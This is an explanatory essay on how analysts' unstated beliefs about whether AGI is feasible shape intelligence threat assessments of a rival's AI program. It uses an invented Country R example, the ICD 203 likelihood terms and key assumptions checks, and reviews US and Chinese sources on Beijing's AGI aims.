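# Structured analytic techniques for exposing assumptions about AGI feasibility in threat assessments

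## How does a belief about AGI get into an estimate of a rival's AI program?

A threat assessment is an intelligence judgment of a rival's capabilities, intentions and likely actions. Governments have long commissioned such assessments of armies and nuclear programs, and they now want them for artificial intelligence. Much of the worry about AI concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Specialists disagree about when anyone could build it. An analyst who estimates a rival's chance of getting AGI has to assume something about whether it can be built, and may leave that assumption unstated.

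Structured analytic techniques are written, step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning visible and open to challenge. Whether they could expose a view about AGI depends on how that view gets into the estimate.

### Three beliefs behind one number

Answering the question "Will the rival have AGI by 2030?" requires three beliefs, only two of which are about the rival.

An estimate of a rival's AI program depends partly on a belief about feasibility, meaning whether anybody, with the best people and the most computing power, could build AGI by a given date. The probability an analyst assigns to this before looking at the rival is the analyst's feasibility prior. Informed people differ enormously on it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who put a 50% chance on AI outperforming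 people at nearly all tasks by 2047. It adds that estimates have since moved much closer, with many people now expecting AGI within a decade and a few maintaining that it has already arrived. Some of this spread comes from definitions. The paper requires AGI to match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, which is a higher bar than matching ordinary people, and an analyst who adopts it should give a lower prior for any given year.

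The estimate also depends on what the rival's leaders believe about AGI. A government that regards AGI as a fantasy will not organize a national effort to reach it, though it may still spend heavily on AI for factories, hospitals and drones. In the case of China, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, separately asks whether Beijing is pursuing AGI or promoting useful but less capable systems.

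The remaining belief is about whether the rival's program can build AGI, supposing AGI is reachable and the rival's leaders want it. Assessing this looks most like ordinary intelligence work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a study of how the US government might run its own AGI program safely, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests watching data centers' electricity use, the effect of export controls, chip smuggling, and the most important institutions and researchers.

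If nobody builds AGI without trying to, the three beliefs combine by multiplication:

headline estimate = (chance that AGI is reachable by the date) × (chance that the rival's leaders go after it, if it is reachable) × (chance that their program succeeds, if it is reachable and they go after it)

The headline estimate is the single probability or phrase that a reader takes away from an assessment. Satellites, intercepts and informants bear mostly on the last two factors. The feasibility prior comes largely from the technical literature, the progress of domestic laboratories and the people the analyst associates with. Intelligence can sometimes inform it too, since a breakthrough in a rival's laboratory would be evidence of what is feasible. Still, the feasibility prior can change the headline estimate more than everything the agency has collected, even when almost none of that collection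 bears on feasibility.

### Mirror imaging

An analyst's own belief about whether AGI is feasible can easily become an assumption about what the rival's leaders believe. Intelligence analysts have long called this mirror imaging, which means assuming that the rival's leaders see the world as the analyst does. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles first written for CIA analysts, describes it as a way of filling gaps in knowledge. An analyst who does not know what the other side is thinking substitutes what the United States would do.

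Both of Heuer's examples involve nuclear weapons. In 1977 US agencies had evidence of what looked like a South African nuclear test site. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, discounted it because they judged South Africa's interests from an American point of view and saw no enemy against whom it could use such a weapon. Two decades later the agencies failed to predict India's nuclear tests, and Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

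In both cases, mirror imaging led analysts to expect too little. With AGI, analysts who attribute their own view of the technology to a foreign government can expect too much or too little. An analyst who thinks AGI is close, and that whoever gets it first will dominate, finds it hard to imagine that a competent foreign government is not racing for it. One who thinks AGI is hype may assume that the same government agrees.

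In a crude form of mirror-imaging, an analyst assumes that the rival's leaders share his degree of belief in AGI and will pursue it with exactly that probability. His feasibility prior then enters the multiplication twice, once as the probability that AGI is feasible and again as the probability that the rival pursues it. If two analysts had priors of 80% and 10%, their estimates would differ by a factor of 8 if they used their priors once and by a factor of 64 if they mirror-imaged in this way, before either had read any reports on the rival.

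According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, three ideas became popular in US policy circles: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. Applied to China, these ideas turned into the conviction that the two countries were locked in a race towards AGI, though none of them concerns what Chinese leaders want. Rendall and colleagues take the prospect of AGI very seriously, but they judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond AGI. Their position shows that an analyst can think AGI is likely to be feasible without assuming that Beijing thinks so too.

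Heuer acknowledges that mirror imaging, or guessing from how one's own side thinks, may be the only option when an analyst has no insight into the other government's thinking. He advises never putting much confidence in it.

### An invented case: Country R

Suppose a policymaker asks two analysts whether Country R will have an AI system able to do most AI research work by the end of 2030. Such a system is narrower than AGI, but it stands in for AGI here because it is easier to tell whether a country has one.

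Analysts A and B have read the same reports. They agree that R has a 60% chance of having the system if such a system is reachable by then, and no chance if it is not. The 60% takes in both the leaders' wishes and the program's ability, and A and B have no quarrel about either. They differ on feasibility alone. A's feasibility prior is 80% and B's is 10%. So:

- A's headline estimate is 0.80 × 0.60 = 48%.
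- B's headline estimate is 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%.

US analysts usually put such figures into words with fixed meanings. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, defines these words in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). An analyst who expresses likelihood must use terms from one of two parallel sets, which share the same seven probability bands.

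| Probability | Terms in ICD 203 | Country R |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance; remote | |
| 5–20% | very unlikely; highly improbable | B's headline estimate (6%) |
| 20–45% | unlikely; improbable | |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance; roughly even odds | A's headline estimate (48%) |
| 55–80% | likely; probable | what both believe if the system is reachable (60%) |
| 80–95% | very likely; highly probable | |
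| 95–99% | almost certain; nearly certain | |

A therefore writes that there is a roughly even chance that R will have the system by the end of 2030, and B writes that it is very unlikely. Both analysts think R is likely to have the system if anyone can, and both put that chance at 60%, so the eightfold gap between their estimates comes entirely from their different priors on feasibility. Neither paper states the judgment about R that they share. A policymaker who reads both papers will conclude that the analysts disagree about R, and will perhaps ask which of them has better sources or whether B has underrated R's engineers, but neither question addresses the reason for the gap.

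Better intelligence on R would not close the gap, and could widen it. If an excellent new source persuaded both analysts to raise the 60% to 90%, A's headline would climb to 72%, which is "likely", while B's would climb to 9%, which is still "very unlikely". The analysts would agree about R, but their headlines would be 63 points apart instead of 42. Even raising the 60% to 100% would leave B at 10%, because a headline estimate built this way can never exceed the feasibility prior.

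Matching headline estimates can also mislead. An analyst with a prior of 20% and the same 60% for R would arrive at 12%, and so would an analyst with a prior of 80% who gives R 15%. A reader would think they agree about R, though their estimates of it differ by a factor of four.

Putting the estimate into words also loses information, because "very unlikely" covers everything from 5% to 20% and a reader can't recover B's 6% from it. A commentator in The Cipher Brief thinks analysts seldom consult the probability bands behind such terms at all, though this is his impression and he gives no count.

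### What a mistake costs

If it turns out that the system can be built, R's chance of having it was 60%, but B's reader was told 6%. If it can't, R's chance was zero, and A's reader spent years preparing for a threat that A had put at about even odds. Which mistake is worse depends on what governments do with the warning.

The atomic bomb is an example of the danger of overestimating a rival. Several scientists on the Manhattan Project, the US program that built the bomb, later came to think that wrong assessments of German and Soviet progress had driven the project's haste. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the project accepted more risk as a result, including a small risk of igniting the atmosphere in the first test. Of the three beliefs, the project was right about feasibility, since it built the bomb, but wrong about its rivals. She fears that leaders who wrongly believe they are in a race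 for AGI, or misjudge how close the race is, may also take chances with a technology they cannot yet control.

Her evidence that such misjudgment has already begun is weaker. She points to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" and US technology shares fell, though later analysis suggested that anyone extrapolating existing trends could have predicted the model's performance. This shows that investors and commentators overreacted, but not that an intelligence agency did. Her remedy is still relevant to agencies. She would separate the people who assess foreign progress from the people building AGI at home, because the builders gain from exaggerated reports about the competition.

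Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could lead competitors to skimp on safety and on the regulation that enforces it, raising the odds of losing control of the AI altogether. Competitors would also automate more of their military decisions, and each side would find it harder to judge the balance of power because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. A state that feared a decisive loss might even consider a preventive attack. These arguments necessarily rest on theory and older arms races. Careless overestimates are a particular concern because a government that starts racing in the belief that its rival already is may give the rival a reason to start.

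Underestimating is also dangerous. Rendall and colleagues count being overtaken among the main risks of the contest, and they warn that policymakers, who have no experience of superintelligent AI, will probably dismiss it as science fiction. They acknowledge that this complacency has an upside, because a government that does not believe in superintelligence will not start a war to prevent it. But such a government will also neglect the danger of AI that escapes control. B's estimate of 6% would encourage this neglect, and readers could not tell that it was a judgment about technology and hardly at all about R.

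### What ICD 203 asks of an analyst

Several rules in ICD 203 apply directly to A and B. ODNI requires analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and to distinguish them from the underlying intelligence. It defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument". Analysts should state an assumption openly when it is the linchpin of the argument or bridges a key gap in the information. They should also explain what happens to the judgment if the assumption proves wrong, and name indicators that would change the judgment if detected.

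The feasibility prior closely fits this description. It is the linchpin of both papers, and it bridges a gap that no collection on R could fill. A could explain the consequences of error in one sentence: if no such system is reachable by the end of 2030, the estimate falls from 48% to zero, and if one certainly is, the estimate rises to 60%. B could write the same sentence with 6% in place of 48%.

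ODNI says that, besides choosing a likelihood term from the table, analysts should give the causes of their uncertainty and explain how far a judgment depends on assumptions. They may also express confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, but they must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A might reasonably have high confidence in the 60% and low confidence in the 80%, but readers can't see that difference once the two are combined into a single "roughly even chance".

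Under a third group of rules, analysts should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially where uncertainty is great or an improbable event would have large effects. B's paper meets both conditions. ODNI also wants customers to be told about significant differences between agencies. If A and B worked for different agencies, someone should tell the policymaker that they disagree. Unless that person had also worked out why, the policymaker would hear only about a dispute over R.

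So an analyst who fully followed ICD 203 would expose their prior belief about whether AGI is feasible, but they have to notice it first. Someone who has thought for years that AGI is imminent, or that it is nonsense, may not recognize this belief as an assumption.

### Mind-sets and the techniques meant to expose them

Heuer's book is about that difficulty. He argues that analysts always bring to a problem a mind-set, a distillation of what they think they know, and that it determines what they notice and how they interpret it. The idea was already current at the CIA. Davis (1992) wrote in *Improving Intelligence Analysis* that analysts estimate when they do not know, and that they depend on mind-set when they estimate.

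Heuer supports the claim with laboratory experiments. In one, psychologists briefly flashed playing cards on a screen, some of them doctored so that the spades were red and the hearts black. People were slower and less accurate with the doctored cards, even after they knew that such cards were in the pack. In another, people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus. Those who started with the blurriest images needed a sharper picture to recognize it than those who started later. Heuer infers that an early impression formed on poor information persists after better information arrives. Recognizing flashed cards is very different from studying a foreign program for months, so the experiments illustrate the mechanism better than they measure its size in an intelligence office. But AGI forecasting meets the conditions he describes, because the evidence is ambiguous and opinions form early.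 For example, when R buys many advanced chips, A sees an attempt to automate research, while B sees a country building cloud services.

Heuer considers it impossible for analysts to clear their minds, so he advises them to make their basic assumptions and reasoning as explicit as possible for others to challenge. Since nobody can question everything, he suggests starting with the assumptions to which the final judgment is most sensitive. He also recommends reviewers from outside the analyst's own branch, because close colleagues probably share the analyst's mind-set. This advice is hard to apply to AGI because AI specialists, who are best able to judge a prior belief about its feasibility, may also be the most committed to one.

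The push to make such advice standard practice came after US agencies wrongly judged in 2002 that Iraq had continuing programs for weapons of mass destruction. The commission that investigated the error found that analysts "were too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions" (quoted by RAND). According to the National Intelligence University, the Iraq estimate and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led Congress in 2004 to require evaluations of analytic work, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007. Teaching manuals appeared at about the same time. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) was a companion to the manual of the CIA's Sherman Kent School, which trains analysts, and the 2009 edition of the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* became the standard public statement of the techniques.

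The 2009 primer sorts structured analytic techniques into three families. Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments more transparent. Contrarian techniques challenge the prevailing view, for instance by appointing a devil's advocate. Imaginative techniques open up new perspectives and scenarios. Two of the procedures that could expose a feasibility prior are diagnostic. In a key assumptions check, analysts list the premises a judgment needs and ask whether each must be true. In analysis of competing hypotheses, they score the evidence against every hypothesis in a matrix. Alternative futures, a small set of contrasting scenarios, is an imaginative technique. The timeline-conditional estimate, which is not among the primer's techniques, is a way of writing the answer. It gives a separate judgment about the rival for each date by which AGI might become reachable, and A and B would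 write the same one.

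## Do published assessments of China's AI program say how likely they think AGI is?

The feasibility priors of Analysts A and B were written out. Anyone reading a real assessment of China has to look for the prior, and four questions help. How does the assessment define AGI? Does it give a probability or a date for AGI? Is its judgment conditional on AGI being feasible? How much of that judgment would still hold if AGI were decades away?

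### US government assessments

In the 2026 edition of their annual unclassified threat survey, the US intelligence agencies devote about a page to AI and never mention AGI (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). They describe AI broadly, as technology that lets machines simulate human learning, problem solving and creativity, which covers today's chatbots and anything that might follow them. They call China the most capable competitor in AI, and write that it aims to displace the United States as global leader by 2030 and is driving adoption at scale with its talent, data and government money. A and B could both agree with this page, because its judgments would hold even if AGI were decades away.

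The page is less neutral in its claim that leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", which the agencies don't explain. A lead of a few months could be worth a great deal if AI is about to automate research, but it may be worth little if AI spreads through the economy as electric motors did.

The agencies write differently about other uncertain technologies. They say that no country has yet built a quantum computer able to break current encryption, call the timeframe "unclear" and list the obstacles, including scaling up the hardware and finding better algorithms and materials. They also write that before the US-led military campaign that began in February 2026, Iran had space-launch vehicles from which it could develop a usable intercontinental missile by 2035, "should Tehran decide to do so". That condition separates what Iran could do from what its leaders want.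 A similar sentence about AGI would also need the condition that AGI can be built at all by the given date.

The agencies' survey covers threats "primarily during the next year", which partly excuses their silence on how likely AGI is. But they also project that missile threats to the US homeland will grow from more than 3,000 missiles now to more than 16,000 by 2035. They offer policymakers more in a classified setting, so the public survey may not reflect their whole view. Their silence could mean that they think AGI is remote, disagree among themselves, or prefer not to discuss it in public.

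In the 2025 edition, as Dawn quoted it, the agencies wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. Under ICD 203, that term means a probability of at least 95%. The 2026 edition states the aim without a likelihood term. In both years the agencies were sure about Beijing's aim, but they did not estimate what AI could become by 2030, which partly determines how much Beijing's success would matter.

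The Pentagon's yearly report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), is more detailed. It describes an army preparing for "intelligentized" warfare, meaning the full integration of AI and big data into its forces. Officials write that the AI features on display at the 2024 Zhuhai air show were either aspirations or modest capabilities for narrow uses. They take large language models, the technology behind chatbots, more seriously. Chinese developers narrowed the gap with the leading US models in 2024, and the officials think such models could help the military write code for cyber operations, answer commanders' questions and tailor propaganda.

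The officials judge that limited access to advanced AI chips held China back in 2024. They list five responses, including getting more out of weaker chips, stockpiling, and buying through shell companies. Huawei, for example, used shell companies to obtain about two million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. These passages don't mention AGI, and the military findings don't depend on it. But the importance of the chips depends on how close AGI is. Two million components are a large step in a dangerous direction if it is close, but will probably end up in cloud services and drones if it isn't.

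Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China. In November 2024 the commission's leading recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like" program to race to and acquire AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. It called for multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies, and the highest defense procurement priority for what they needed. The commission gave no date or probability for AGI, though hardly anyone would fund a crash program for something they expected to be 40 years away. By calling for a race, it also assumed that Beijing was pursuing AGI.

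The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) includes "The AI tech stack" among its topics. According to *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية*, an article from Syria's state news agency, SANA, the commission found that the Chinese military is seeking Nvidia chips for its AI systems and practiced AI-assisted target recognition in this year's exercises, and that China still depends on foreign suppliers for the most advanced processors, memory and chipmaking equipment. This second-hand account comes from a weak source, but it matches the Pentagon's description. Findings of this kind don't depend on whether AGI is near or far.

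### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

Outside analysts debate AGI openly, but they mostly argue about whether China's leaders want it. The main alternative view is that the leaders have a diffusion strategy, a national policy of spreading existing AI widely through the economy and the military rather than trying to reach AGI first.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, staged this dispute as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, with evidence from early 2025. It asked whether Chinese policymakers, laboratories and investors are "AGI-pilled", meaning they believe that AI able to surpass people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains is likely within years, not decades, and that the prospect justifies large investments. The definition and rough date are part of the belief ChinaTalk is looking for in China, and it gives no date of its own.

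The Believer first cites the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, which stressed the development of "artificial general intelligence" in spring 2023. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion RMB (about $140 billion) for AI over five years. The next month Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, that the world was passing from weak to strong AI.

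The Skeptic replies that the Politburo's phrase, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", and that a *People's Daily* article explained it that way a couple of months later. When the industry ministry invited projects on "AGI", it wanted data centers with 1,024 chips by 2025, while US companies were building clusters of 100,000. The ministry listed AGI alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The Bank of China's money also covered robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing.

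ChinaTalk sides with the Skeptic, most firmly on government policy, where it finds no clear evidence that senior officials expect AGI soon. It says it would change its view if the government or major investors radically centralized resources while changing their public tone. The Politburo's phrase is the most direct evidence about the top leadership, so its ambiguity matters a great deal. American readers who expect AGI soon will naturally read the phrase in the stronger sense, which is the mirror imaging that Heuer warned about.

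Later testimony supports the Skeptic. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. He attached no likelihood term to this claim. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) similarly describes Chinese companies as playing a different game from American ones, though they too are rushing to build world-class models.

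The best evidence for this reading is Xi's own words. In the official account quoted in the American Enterprise Institute's *China's AI Strategy*, he lists China's data, complete industrial system and many uses for AI, and calls for deeply integrating AI with industry. *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (Yu 2026), an article in the Party journal *Qiushi* by the head of a state technology institute, likewise presents AI as a driver of industrial transformation. The Chinese scholar Di goes further in *China's AI Strategy*, treating the American search for a "singularity", when machines overtake people, as costly and China's "AI plus" policy of putting AI into every industry as pragmatic.

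Public statements can be misleading. When the Skeptic quoted a vice premier's promise that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition", the Believer dismissed it as diplomacy meant to calm Washington. But a very large program would be hard to keep secret, because data centers need enormous amounts of electricity.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argue in their 2025 work on the city of Wuhan that China is pursuing AGI by embedding AI in factories, commerce and city government, as well as building bigger language models. The embedded systems might grow more general by learning from the real world. ChinaTalk's Believer cites as related evidence the AGI initiatives announced by Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong, which include roadmaps for brain-inspired AI and causal reasoning. The Skeptic notes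 that the details of these initiatives are about healthcare, urban management and self-driving cars.

Both camps are looking at much the same projects. The Skeptic sees an AI system that runs city traffic as evidence of a diffusion strategy, while Hannas and Chang may see it as a step towards AGI. Which reading seems natural depends partly on whether an analyst thinks such systems could lead to general intelligence. An analyst who thinks they cannot will see no AGI program in Wuhan. So a prior about technical feasibility can also shape judgments about China's intentions, even though the two seem unrelated.

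The argument about chips is also unresolved. The Believer blames US export controls for China's lack of giant clusters. The Skeptic blames a lack of belief in AGI, because China added over a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among small, underused data centers. The Pentagon's account of that year supports the Believer's claim that chips were scarce, but a country with a diffusion strategy would also want more chips than it can get.

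### What Chinese laboratories are working on

The heads of China's AI companies speak more openly about AGI than its officials do. ChinaTalk quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that AGI is the company's destination. Alibaba's Eddie Wu calls AGI his company's ultimate goal and defines it as AI able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. But Baidu's Robin Li says that today's best AI is far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there.

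In early 2025 the Skeptic could point out that investors weren't backing these ambitions, as none of the major start-ups was worth more than $3.3 billion, leaving aside DeepSeek, which had no outside investors. That argument has weakened. In September 2026 Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, said it would spend about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising round on its next models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. American spending is still far larger. Brookings puts the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced for this year at $650 billion.

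Z.ai's plan is part of a wider interest in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. This is close to the system that A and B were asked about. According to the South China Morning Post (2026), the reasoning is that whoever gets there first would leave competitors far behind.

In September, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published a five-stage road map for AI that improves itself. In CNA's summary, a system at the lowest stage carries out improvement procedures designed by engineers. It then starts choosing how to upgrade itself, and later decides what new information or experience it needs. At the highest stage, it keeps refining the methods by which AI improves. A chatbot that corrects its own answer doesn't count, because an improvement must outlast the task and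 pass to successor systems. The researchers think the path is fairly clear in software engineering but much harder in robotics and scientific discovery.

A team working on the problem gave no timetable, so it also did not state how feasible it assumed AGI to be. Its paper had not been peer reviewed. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the team acknowledged that the cost of developing and testing each new system might exceed the benefit. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating ever better AI by itself is "nonsense", since it would also have to improve its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

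Working systems are more modest than the road map. New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking* describes ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University that proposes changes to AI models, runs the experiments and uses the results to choose what to try next. In one test, it improved a model component by 0.97 points on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.34 for a human design. Xu Weixian, one of its developers, said that people always supply the purpose and the core ideas. This is evidence that Chinese researchers want to automate AI research and can automate parts of it, but it is not much evidence about whether they could automate most of it by 2030.

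Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told a Beijing summit in January 2026 that Chinese teams can usually reproduce something within months once others have shown it can be done. He added that China may lack enough people willing to take very risky bets on new approaches, according to the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). If he is right, a country like R might have a poor chance of building AGI first and a good chance of building it second. A single figure for R's chances, such as the 60% that A and B share, combines these two chances.

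Some people in China who take AGI seriously don't want to hurry. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences discusses superintelligence and its safety with a *People's Daily* commentator. ChinaTalk's Believer had argued that nobody worries about the dangers of AI they consider impossible. That seems right, but the worry shows only that some influential people in China think such AI is possible, and it is at least as good a reason to go slowly as to race.

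### Assuming AGI for the sake of argument

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, is the clearest about its premise. Stokes defines AGI as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, declines to judge whether or when anyone will build it, and assumes a world in which it is imminent or already exists. He interprets developments in China through four "lenses" and finds a messy, still-developing mix of all four. He concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but isn't the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and may never be.

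This judgment about China doesn't depend on the stipulation, since it concerns what Chinese officials and companies are doing now, but the later parts of the report do. Stokes proposes five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political effects. He doubts that having AGI would automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into something useful at a reasonable cost. He then works through four phases, from both countries pursuing AGI to both having it.

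CNAS's recommendations depend to different degrees on its stipulation that AGI is feasible. Diplomatic channels with China on AI and better tracking of the most capable systems would be worth having without it, but preparing to reverse engineer or steal Chinese AGI makes sense only if China might build it. In the terms used for Country R, CNAS sets the feasibility prior to 100% and works out what follows, so readers must decide how much to discount the more expensive preparations. Analyst A would discount them much less than Analyst B.

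*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is a collection of papers that Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute, commissioned jointly with RAND. Its summary opens with "As humanity approaches the technological capacity to develop" AGI, and later describes the race between the leading powers as "likely to intensify". It uses "likely" for the race but states the approach of AGI, on which the race depends, as fact in a subordinate clause.

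Writers can also report the disagreement and still argue for some action. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), participants in its discussions of AGI and global risk held widely varying views on timelines, though several noted that expert forecasts had shortened. They concluded that governments should plan early as a precaution, and they cautioned against describing US-Chinese competition as a simple race. They preferred to define advanced AI by what it can do, such as automating much of research and development, because definitions based on benchmarks are a poor guide to strategic risk.

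### Where each document leaves the reader

The table applies the four questions to six assessments.

| Document | Definition of AGI | Probability or date for AGI | Conditional on AGI? | If AGI were decades away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026 | none; the term is absent | unstated | no | the judgments about China would stand |
| U.S. Department of Defense, 2025 (AI passages) | none; the term is absent | unstated | no | the military findings would stand; the chips would matter less |
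| US-China commission, 2024 (AGI recommendation) | at least human level in all cognitive domains, and better than the sharpest minds | unstated, but the proposal needs AGI to be fairly near | no | the case for a crash program would collapse |
| ChinaTalk, on early 2025 | surpasses people in essentially all relevant cognitive domains | unstated; "years rather than decades" is the belief it looks for in China | no | the verdict on Beijing's aims would stand |
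| Chan, 2026 (statement of China's goal) | none | unstated | no | the statement would stand |
| CNAS, 2026 | human level on a wide variety of tasks | openly withheld; AGI is stipulated | yes | the reading of China today would stand; preparations for Chinese AGI would lose their purpose |

None of the six gives a probability for AGI, and only CNAS says it has set the question aside. The omission does little harm in most of the others, since their main judgments describe what China has or wants now, and A and B could agree on them. The exception is the commission's 2024 recommendation, which also calls for the most money. A member of Congress with B's prior ought to vote against it, while one with A's prior might well vote for it.

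## What does a key assumptions check bring to light in a claim about a rival's AGI program?

The US-China commission asked Congress for a crash program without saying that it expected AGI soon. Analysts use the key assumptions check to catch such omissions. A key assumption is a hypothesis that analysts have accepted as true and built an assessment on, often without noticing.

### The procedure

The CIA's 2009 primer gives four steps, and recommends taking them at the start of a project:

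1. Write down the current judgment where everyone can see it.
2. List all the premises, stated and unstated, that must be true for the judgment to hold.
3. Challenge each premise by asking why it must be true and whether it holds under all conditions.
4. Cut the list to the premises that must be true, and work out what information would show each of them to be false.

*Key Assumptions Check*, an online guide, lists questions that help with the third step. How confident are we in this assumption, and why? What could undermine it? Is it a settled fact or a key uncertainty? Was it once true but less so now? Would the judgment change much if the assumption were wrong? The question about the past matters a great deal for AGI, because an analyst who decided ten years ago that nobody would build it by 2030 had good reasons then and should ask which of them still hold.

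The primer's example is the hunt for a sniper around Washington in 2002. Investigators first assumed that he was a single white man with military training, driving a white van. In the check, "acting alone" becomes "highly likely but not certain". A credible eyewitness had reported the van, but the suburbs had more than 70,000 registered white vans. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet. The CIA worked this example out after the arrests. Even with that hindsight, the check would only have weakened the wrong beliefs, because anyone told that the sniper was "highly likely" to be alone would still have looked for one man.

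The Defense Intelligence Agency's 2008 primer has no key assumptions check, but this doesn't imply rejection, since the primer repeats the CIA's techniques only where the agency's own practice differs. The agency tries to catch assumptions earlier, when analysts frame the question. One of its examples of a bad question is "When China launches rockets into Taiwan, will the Taiwanese government collapse?", which takes the attack for granted. "How will China's military use AGI?" similarly takes for granted that China will have AGI. The agency suggests asking "why" of a question, turning the answer into a new question, and repeating this until the real problem emerges. It says that practiced analysts need only five to ten minutes to frame an issue properly.

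Later versions of the check add a grading step. IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, which follows a 2015 book by Beebe and Pherson, tells analysts to bring in outsiders and classify the assumptions as supported, uncertain or unsupported.

### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

A long list of assumptions is not much use until someone works out which ones matter. Douglas MacEachin, who managed the CIA's work on arms control, had learned what officials could use while working in a policymaking office. According to *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a blog post on Heuer's book, he advocated "linchpin analysis", which required analysts to spell out their assumptions about the key variables in a problem. He called the variables drivers and the assumptions linchpins. In the case of Country R, one driver is how fast AI improves, and the matching linchpin in A's paper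 is that AI will be able to do most AI research work by the end of 2030.

A passage in Heuer's book describes the failure that a key assumptions check is supposed to prevent. Experts start from plausible premises, reason correctly, agree almost unanimously and turn out to be wrong. The error is in one premise, which came from their own model of the situation rather than from evidence. Sometimes information that should have made them doubt it was available all along. The passage gives no count of such cases, but A's estimate could easily become one, because A's multiplication is correct but the 80% comes from A's model of how AI progresses.

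RAND's assumption-based planning applies similar thinking to plans. Planners look for assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would have to change if they failed, and vulnerable, meaning they could fail during the life of the plan. For each one, they choose signposts, which are events that would warn of its failure, and decide what they could do to protect the assumption or prepare for it to fail.

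Someone still has to judge which assumptions are vulnerable. *Assumption Surfacing*, a guide to a similar method, has people grade each assumption by its impact and by how plausible they find it, and treats those rated high on both as the most crucial. This rule is sensible for AGI because analysts who believe AGI is feasible will rate that assumption as plausible rather than vulnerable, and it will still go to the top of the list.

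### The check on A's estimate

The table lists the premises behind A's 48% for Country R.

| Premise | About R or AI in general? | If it is false | Possible signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and the reader mean the same thing by "most AI research work" | AI in general | the 48% answers a question the reader did not ask | specialists disagree about whether an existing system qualifies |
| Such a system is reachable by the end of 2030 | AI in general | the estimate falls to zero | the leading laboratories stop improving on long research tasks |
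| More computing power is enough to reach it | AI in general | the date may slip, and R's chip supply reveals less | larger training runs bring much smaller gains |
| R's leaders want it | R | the estimate falls to about zero | R spreads its money across many uses of existing AI |
| R can get the chips | R and its suppliers | the 60% falls | R's new data centers stand empty |

Intelligence on R would mainly reveal the last two signposts.

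The warning depends on the second premise. If A deletes that premise without replacing it, the paper no longer supports any headline estimate, and only the 60% that A and B share remains.

If B runs the same check, B's list will also begin with a premise about feasibility, but the opposite one. A policymaker comparing the two lists would see that the analysts disagree about AI and agree about R.

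The third premise is easy to overlook because it affects how A interprets the evidence about R. A shipment of chips to R matters a lot if computing power is the main obstacle to AGI, but less if the obstacle is a missing idea. In that case, a talented research group with modest equipment could be the greater worry. So A can't check the premise about chips without also checking the premise about computing power, although a list presents them as separate items.

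### Anthropic's two scenarios

Real texts seldom state their timing as openly as *2028* (2026), by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The text describes two versions of the year 2028, "when we expect transformative AI systems to have arrived", and associates transformative AI with a "country of geniuses in a data center".

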